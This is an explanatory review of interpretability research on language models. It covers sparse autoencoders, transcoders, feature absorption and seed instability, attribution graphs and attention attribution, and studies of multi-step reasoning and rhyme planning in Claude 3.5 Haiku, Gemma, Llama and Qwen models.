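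Feature absorption is more troublesome because it is difficult to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that activated on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. Another feature, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, activated instead. Ablating this "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but ablating it had no significant effect after the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S" was removed. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

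A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activations on "short" are p + s. With one feature for each direction, both must have activity 1, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. If the "short" feature instead has the direction (p + s)/√2, it can rebuild p + s by itself with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, provided the "starts with S" feature stays off. That feature does stay off if its encoder row is p − s instead of p, because its dot product with the activations is then 0 on "short" and 1 on every other word starting with "S". The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short".

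Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature is active only if a more general one is too. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of openly available ones. Anyone who relied on a single feature to detect deception, for instance, could miss cases that a more specific feature had absorbed. It is less clear how much absorption affects transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* found about as much of it in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, saw neither splitting nor absorption in the transcoders they trained in the standard way.

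### No natural size for a dictionary

Larger SAEs divide features more finely, but they also contain features that smaller ones miss, so choosing a size means more than choosing a level of detail. Leask and colleagues showed this by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some features made the smaller SAE's reconstruction worse because they repeated what it already contained. Others improved it by adding information it had missed. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 features had nothing like it.

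Larger SAEs also merge properties that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one has room for nine, one for each combination, so only one is active for each object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

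To look for such mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". When they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the original features were not just sums of simpler ones.

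Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They conclude that no size of SAE provides such a set, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They tested only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and left open whether canonical units exist that another method could find.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs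 with about 32,000 features each, trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored well, but the other SAE had no counterpart. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. SAEs agreed less when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained longer, and those with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

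Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the features of one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, since the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

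Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in each run. An SAE may therefore capture a real group of directions but divide it up arbitrarily, so that the region is stable across runs even though the individual features are not. Similarly, two people could describe positions on the same field using pairs of axes set at different angles, and none of their axes would match.

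A dictionary's stability also depends on its settings, such as how many features can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. The paper also reports that statistics from a single training run can predict which features will be stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, these statistics rank the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency of activity alone. Researchers could therefore flag features likely to be unstable without training a second dictionary.

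Transcoders, which matter more for circuits, are less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only 22,000 (about 2%) did, and these accounted for 14% of all feature activity. In most of the transcoders, more than half of the stable features matched single neurons of the MLP layer.

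Many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which would explain why they changed with the seed. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features moved far from their starting directions, so the training method may be part of the cause. Shabalin and Piotrowski's seed comparison doesn't cover CLTs, the kind of dictionary Anthropic used for its graphs.

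### Nested dictionaries and several levels of description

One response to splitting and absorption is to change the training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a set of nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The first few features have to rebuild the activations by themselves, then a larger set that includes them has to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the main part of the loss is

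Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over the chosen sizes. In an ordinary SAE of theirs with 300 features, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature had absorbed the name. Nesting removes the incentive for this. If the female-words feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "Lily" feature only to a larger one, then the smallest dictionary has to rebuild "Lily" without the specific feature, and a hole would increase the loss.

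On artificial data with known general and specific features, the nested SAE recovered both, while an ordinary one showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, nesting greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features across runs or sparsity levels.

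Another response is to accept, as Williams and colleagues do, that there need not be one right set of features. For example, "punctuation" and "comma" both correctly describe the same mark. Ameisen and colleagues expect interpretable concepts to exist at several levels of abstraction, and researchers to want different levels for different purposes. In June 2026, Anthropic described an SAE trained on a model's activations averaged over a whole turn in a conversation. In one conversation, where the model answered a number puzzle incorrectly, this SAE and an ordinary one gave valid descriptions that could not replace each other. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the most active feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

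This view accounts well for splitting, since a broad feature and its narrower parts can all be real. It doesn't justify absorption, because a feature like "starts with S, except for 'short'" is a by-product of the sparsity penalty rather than a sensible level of description. It also doesn't explain why two dictionaries of the same size, which ought to describe the model at about the same level, share so few features.

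Gerasimov and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on seeds more directly. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. However, a feature that the language model never uses could still recur across SAEs and be selected.

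## How is a connection between two features measured?

A dictionary shows which features are active on a prompt, but not how they affect one another. Ameisen and colleagues measure those effects with an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's computation on a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the dictionary's errors and the likely outputs. Its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym.

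Direct effects are hard to define in the original model because the contributions of different features don't simply add up. Suppose one feature adds (3, 0) to the residual stream, another adds (0, 4), and the model normalises the sum by dividing it by its length. The sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so the first feature's contribution shrinks from 3 to 0.6. Without the second feature, the length would be 3 and the contribution would be 1. The first feature's effect therefore depends on the second. Attention causes a similar problem, since one feature can change where a head attends and so change how much of other features' output the head carries to later tokens.

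### A stand-in for one prompt

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. They start from the replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the MLP layers. They then run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers it divides by during normalisation, and hold both constant. Finally, at each token position and layer, they subtract the CLT's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a fixed vector, which appears in the graph as an error node.

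Everything between two features is now multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. A head multiplies whatever it reads by a constant share and a constant matrix, and normalisation divides by a constant. The residual stream at any position is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and error vectors, some of which heads have carried over from earlier positions. A feature reads the stream by taking a dot product with its encoder row, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. So for any feature t,

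input to t = edge from s₁ + edge from s₂ + edge from s₃ + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are all the earlier nodes that can reach it. The only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold. If the total exceeds the threshold, it becomes the feature's activity, and otherwise the feature stays off.

The local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on the prompt it was built for. This is weak evidence that the two models work in the same way, because error nodes correct whatever the CLT gets wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to an approximation of a curve near one point, which fits well there but can become less accurate further away. To find out how much the models diverge, researchers have to change features in both and compare the results.

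### The edge formula

The graph has an output node for each token needed to reach 95% of the model's probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the acronym example, "DAG" alone has a probability of 99.2%. A feature that is active at several positions gets a separate node at each. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge = aₛ · Σ_ℓ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · eₜ

The first factor, aₛ, is the source's activity on this prompt. The vector dₛ(ℓ) is what the source writes to layer ℓ, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how that vector changes on its way to the target, and eₜ is the target's encoder row, the pattern the target responds to.

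The matrix J is a sum over all routes from the source to the target. At each layer along a route, the vector either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through one attention head. The head multiplies the vector by the recorded attention share and by the head's OV matrix, and the result goes to the same position or a different one. If the source and target are at different positions, every route includes at least one head. No route passes through an MLP layer or another feature, so when one feature affects another through a third, the graph shows two edges.

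A single backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives all the edges into one target, so researchers don't have to list the routes one by one. The computation needed to build a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that these edges are exact once the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed, which is not true of other ways of building circuits from features.

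Because the formula multiplies by the source's activity, an inactive feature has no edges, and the graph leaves it out. This can hide part of an explanation, since a model's answer may depend on a feature being suppressed. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they first need to suspect that it matters, and a CLT has millions of candidates.

### What the acronym graph contains

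The graph for "DAG" has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features at the end of the prompt that promote the word's first letter in the right place. Ameisen and colleagues label these "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G". They feed a "say DAG" feature and the output. The features for each word also have direct edges to the output, which represent effects that attention heads carry without passing through later features. Other features respond to the start of an acronym and to the "N" already in the prompt.

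One of the features on these paths, "say DA_", shows how the inputs add up. Its three largest inputs in the published graph are +0.098 from a feature for "digital", +0.083 from a feature for "analyses", and +0.071 from an error node in layer 12. A feature for "Group" lowers the total by 0.011. An error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so the part of the feature's activity that comes from it cannot be traced further.

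On some prompts, errors prevent researchers from tracing most connections. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing code in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the inputs to the features associated with refusal. The CLT had probably seen little text like this in training.

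### From edges to influence

A direct edge can understate how much a feature matters, because much of the feature's effect may pass through other features. In an example with invented numbers, three features are active: one for "Digital", one for "National", and a "say DA_" feature at the last position. The only output is "DAG".

The "Digital" feature has an activity of 4 and writes the vector (1, 0) per unit of activity. A head at the last position gives "Digital" an attention share of 0.5, and its OV matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so (0, 0.5) reaches the last position. The encoder row of "say DA_" is (0.3, 1.8), and its dot product with (0, 0.5) is 0.9. The edge from "Digital" to "say DA_" is therefore 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If "National" contributes another 0.4, the input to "say DA_" is 4. Assuming this exceeds the threshold, its activity is also 4. In this example, the edges into the output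 are 8 from "say DA_", 1.6 from "Digital" and −0.4 from "National".

To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the minus signs and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1. The output's shares are then 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the shares for "say DA_" are 0.90 from "Digital" and 0.10 from "National". A matrix A holds all these shares and so gives the influence along paths of one edge. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths of two edges, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

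B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In this example no path has more than two edges, so A³ and all later terms are zero.

| Feature | Direct influence on "DAG" (A) | Through "say DA_" (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 0.16 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.88 |
| "say DA_" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "National" | 0.04 | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.12 |

"Digital" has a greater total influence than "say DA_", although its direct edges alone would make it seem much less important. Pruning keeps nodes in descending order of total influence as long as their combined share stays within a chosen threshold. The three totals add up to 1.80, of which "Digital" accounts for 49%, and "Digital" and "say DA_" together account for 93%. At a threshold of 95%, pruning keeps these two and removes "National".

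An influence score ignores signs, so a feature that strongly lowers the output ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. The score shows that a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

### Cutting a graph down to size

With around a hundred features active at each token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two stages. They first keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

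The measure behind that last figure is the completeness score, the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too. For a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues published the results for four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
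|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The numbers provide no natural cutoff for pruning. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them to keep the graph readable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the same kind of edge, keeps the same share of the influence as they do when it prunes nodes (80%) but a smaller share when it prunes edges (95%). Two researchers can therefore draw different graphs of the same computation without either making a mistake.

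A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only the influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement. One likely reason is that their paths are longer and errors enter at every step. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, only 64% remains after two steps and 51% after three.

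Researchers still use these scores to compare dictionaries. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested four CLT designs on 100 prompts, and the best one lets the number of active features vary between layers. With 360 active features per token, it beat a design with a fixed number for each layer by 0.04 on replacement but by only 0.008 on completeness. The design that came second on replacement had the worst reconstruction of the four, but it had 452 active features per token, which gave influence more routes around the error nodes. A dictionary can therefore score well partly by using more features, which makes the graph harder to read.

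### Supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers merge related nodes by hand into supernodes, which makes the published diagrams much simpler. The acronym graph, for example, has three "Digital" features that matter on this prompt only because the word starts with "D". All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. The "say D_" supernode combines six features, while "say _A" has only one.

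How Ameisen and colleagues group features depends on what they want to explain. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar edges. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the choice, for example by clustering features with similar output vectors or similar connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The connection between two groups, or supernodes, is a weighted average over the features in the receiving group, with more weight given to features that draw more of their input from outside the group.

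Researchers also use judgement in deciding what to leave out of a diagram. To do a sum, the model may need features that identify the text as a maths problem, but a diagram of how it adds the numbers usually omits them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain. The completeness score of 0.70 therefore applies to the 55-node graph, not to the final diagram, which has only a few boxes.

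### What frozen attention hides

"National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend. The graph couldn't show such an effect, because it holds the attention patterns fixed.

On some prompts, this omission removes the step that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. They don't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

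Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like the following multiple-choice question. They asked the model in what year World War II ended and offered 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model chose B. The graph connects the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer, but it doesn't show why the model chose B over A or C. By inspecting the features by hand, the researchers found three that were active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these mattered. They could only guess how the attention heads used them.

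### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill the gap. A head's score for attending from position i to position j is, as before, xᵢ · B · xⱼ. If we write each residual stream x as a sum of dictionary features, plus a constant and an error, and multiply out, we get

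score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ · gₙ · (dₘ · B · dₙ) + terms with constants or errors

Here fₘ is the activity of feature m at position i, where the head attends from (the query side), and gₙ is the activity of feature n at position j, where it attends to (the key side). The vectors dₘ and dₙ are the features' directions. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the features on one side when those on the other are fixed. If a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is off, the pair adds nothing. The terms in brackets depend only on the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats them as the head's fixed potentials, which the activities on a given prompt scale.

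An ordinary edge in an attribution graph has one source feature, whereas an attention score depends on a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the earlier "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt that ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". One contribution to the score comes from a "Mary" feature on the query side and a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Another comes from features for the names of aunts and uncles on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt and uncle features, contribute little. At least two separate feature pairs therefore lead the head to attend to "Sue".

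Explaining a head's attention is useful only if we know which heads produced a given edge. This is hard to determine in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers. With ten heads per layer, a vector that crosses five layers has 11 options at each one (any of the heads, or staying in the residual stream), which makes 161,051 routes without counting the positions it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate how much every head contributed to it.

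### What the pairs revealed

For "Aunt Sally", the method found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names on the query side match features for titles on the key side. These heads carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The match is therefore partly between categories, not only between the two copies of "Aunt". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

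The model answers the multiple-choice question much as the researchers had guessed. The important heads match a "correct answer" feature on the key side with query features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The constant on the query side also contributes, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without such a question. This explains only how the model chooses B once it has marked 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II, but error nodes hid the inputs from other words that would explain how.

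The clearest case for including attention heads in the graph comes from a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this. Tracing back from each answer led to much the same features on the word "banana", but different heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and produces a feature for plausible properties. Another set attends to it when the colour doesn't fit and produces a feature for discordant statements.

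The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. When asked whether 18 + 5 is 23, the model appears to match the "5" with a feature for numbers spaced five apart, rather than compute the sum and compare it. A graph that lists only features and adds up the heads between them would not show the difference between the two answers.

### The price of the extra detail

Kamath and colleagues gave up one of the main advantages of the earlier graphs when they switched from transcoders to SAEs. Edges that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the exact prompt and be hard to interpret. The researchers had tried keeping transcoders and adding learned features for attention, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

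The number of pairs is another difficulty. If a hundred features are active at each of two positions, one head's score for those positions has 10,000 terms, and a model has many heads and many pairs of positions. Researchers therefore read only the largest terms. Several heads may also share a function. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending.

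A head's attention to a word also depends on the scores of the other words, because softmax turns the scores into shares of a fixed total. A head may therefore attend to one word mainly because the others scored even lower. The method can break down the score for every position, but researchers still have to look through the results by hand to find which of the other scores mattered.

### Attention in the graphs of 2026

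*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presents a tool that calculates these pairs on demand for any two tokens in a text. The team used it to re-examine a head that had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which the head attended most strongly contained such a question. In other texts, it helped to label the sentiment of a passage or to follow a dialogue between two speakers.

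The features differed in each case, but the head similarly attended to something that earlier features had marked as relevant and copied it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, although they looked at only a handful of examples. The label "answer selection" was too specific because it came from one narrow set of prompts. Feature labels based on only a few example texts can have the same problem.

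The pairs can show why a head attends to a word when the words themselves don't explain it. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". The largest contribution to this attention came from the pairing of an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambia feature on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features into the stream at "a". The later head tends to link places that don't belong together, and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

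However, a list of pairs doesn't give a rule for what a head does. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokeniser splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the main pair is a feature for "1" and a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tested all of these years and found that the head attends strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the pairs had not shown.

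In the longer term, the team aims to replace attention heads with simpler units that each do one thing, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. The research group OpenMOSS has built a version of this, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Its "complete replacement models" combine transcoders with learned attention units, and the website Neuronpedia can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each attention unit has its own node, and selecting it shows the pairs of features that explain where it attends.

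Luger and colleagues regard such methods as incomplete. Each learned unit writes in only one direction, so a general behaviour such as copying whatever word comes next has to be split among many units. The part that decides where a unit attends also remains as complicated as in an ordinary head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the properties that a head matches, without training a dictionary.

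Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most of its attention connections become exactly zero. Accounting for 90% of the effect along a graph's edges took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the resulting model than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same answers differently.

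## What have these graphs shown about how a model reaches an answer?

The most detailed results come from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their published cases from these successes and call them a biased sample, so the cases can show that a mechanism exists in the model, but not how common it is. The researchers first labelled and grouped the features, then changed those features in the original model to see whether the effects matched the graph.

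### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigns "Austin" a probability of 98%. The graph for this answer has two main paths. In the first, features for "Dallas", with some contribution from features for "state", activate a supernode of Texas features, each of which responds to a different Texan subject. In the second, features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the score of "Austin", in part directly and in part through a shared group of "say Austin" features.

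The graph also contains an edge that runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. The model therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association between the two cities.

Suppressing one path at a time showed that each contributes something different. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one (Albany, 34% probability; Sacramento, 33%). When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

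The strongest evidence for the intermediate step is the swap of Texas for California, which the researchers repeated with features from four other prompts:

| Place in the other prompt | Features replacing Texas | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
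| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The replacements that aren't US states needed four times the strength, which may mean they fit less naturally into this circuit. The "Dallas" features stayed active during the California swap, so the shortcut was still available, yet "Austin" disappeared from the likely answers. This doesn't prove that the shortcut is weak, because the researchers had pushed the Texas features well below zero, where they work against "Austin" instead of merely failing to support it.

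Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for this kind of two-step question look similar in Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model from a different company.

### A rhyme prepared at the line break

A model that writes one word at a time could produce a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and choose a suitable word at the end, or it could select possible endings first and write towards one of them. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find the first method when they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

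The graph for "rabbit" supported the second possibility. Much of the activity that led to the word was at the newline token, the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these feed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are the same ones that respond when the model reads about rabbits or habits.

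To test this, the researchers changed features at the line break, kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed, and looked at the model's probabilities for the final word. Without any change, "rabbit" had a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound, the most likely endings were "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which fit the sentence but don't rhyme. When they also switched on features for an "ee" sound, "chimpanzee" became the most likely ending, at 42%.

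The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switched on a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token after another. The line ended in "green" only when they made the change at the line break.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after the words "His hunger was", the model finished the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

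"Rabbit" was one of several endings the model might have used. In 500 randomly sampled second lines, 34% ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features reduced the share ending in "rabbit" to 2%. When the "rabbit" and "habit" features were both suppressed and "green" was added, 73% of lines ended in "green".

The researchers then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. Many of these lines no longer rhymed. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." So a strong enough signal at the line break can determine the ending. The suppression experiments are better evidence of what the model does normally, because they remove features that were already active. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word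 features in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it so that the future word fits. Claude 3.5 Haiku did both in the rabbit example. Researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results.

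When given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence that the model had planned this. Suppressing its "habit" features did not change the words leading up to the rhyme. The paper suggests that the model improvises, combining cues from sound and topic late in the line.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the position experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B using openly available cross-layer transcoders. In one Gemma example, adding an "around" feature at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, raised the probability of "around" to 46%. Adding it at any of the other 31 positions left the probability near zero. A correction from July 2026 reports that changes at the line break had no effect in either model. One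 would expect an effect just before the output from a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment.

The largest comparison, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Linear probes were first trained to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these activations carried clear information about the word. Ma and Rui then ran the model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied the residual stream at the line break into the run on the original line, and checked whether the second line followed the copied rhyme. It did so only in Gemma 3 27B, in up to 63% of cases. The other models relied throughout on the last word of the first line, even when the probes could predict the rhyme from the line break.

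In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line in the earlier layers, and on the line break from around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the line break. Changing any one head alone had no measurable effect.

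*What's the plan?* (2026) hints at how two models of similar size can differ. Gemma 2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when no rhyme is needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks, and steering the rhyme at those positions doesn't work.

| Model | Effect on the rhyme of changing activity at the line break | Source |
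|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strong | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Up to 63% follow the new rhyme | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 9B | Present | *What's the plan?* |
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | None | Jacopin |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | *What's the plan?* |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B | Almost none | Ma and Rui |

Size alone can't explain this pattern, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model shows the effect and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

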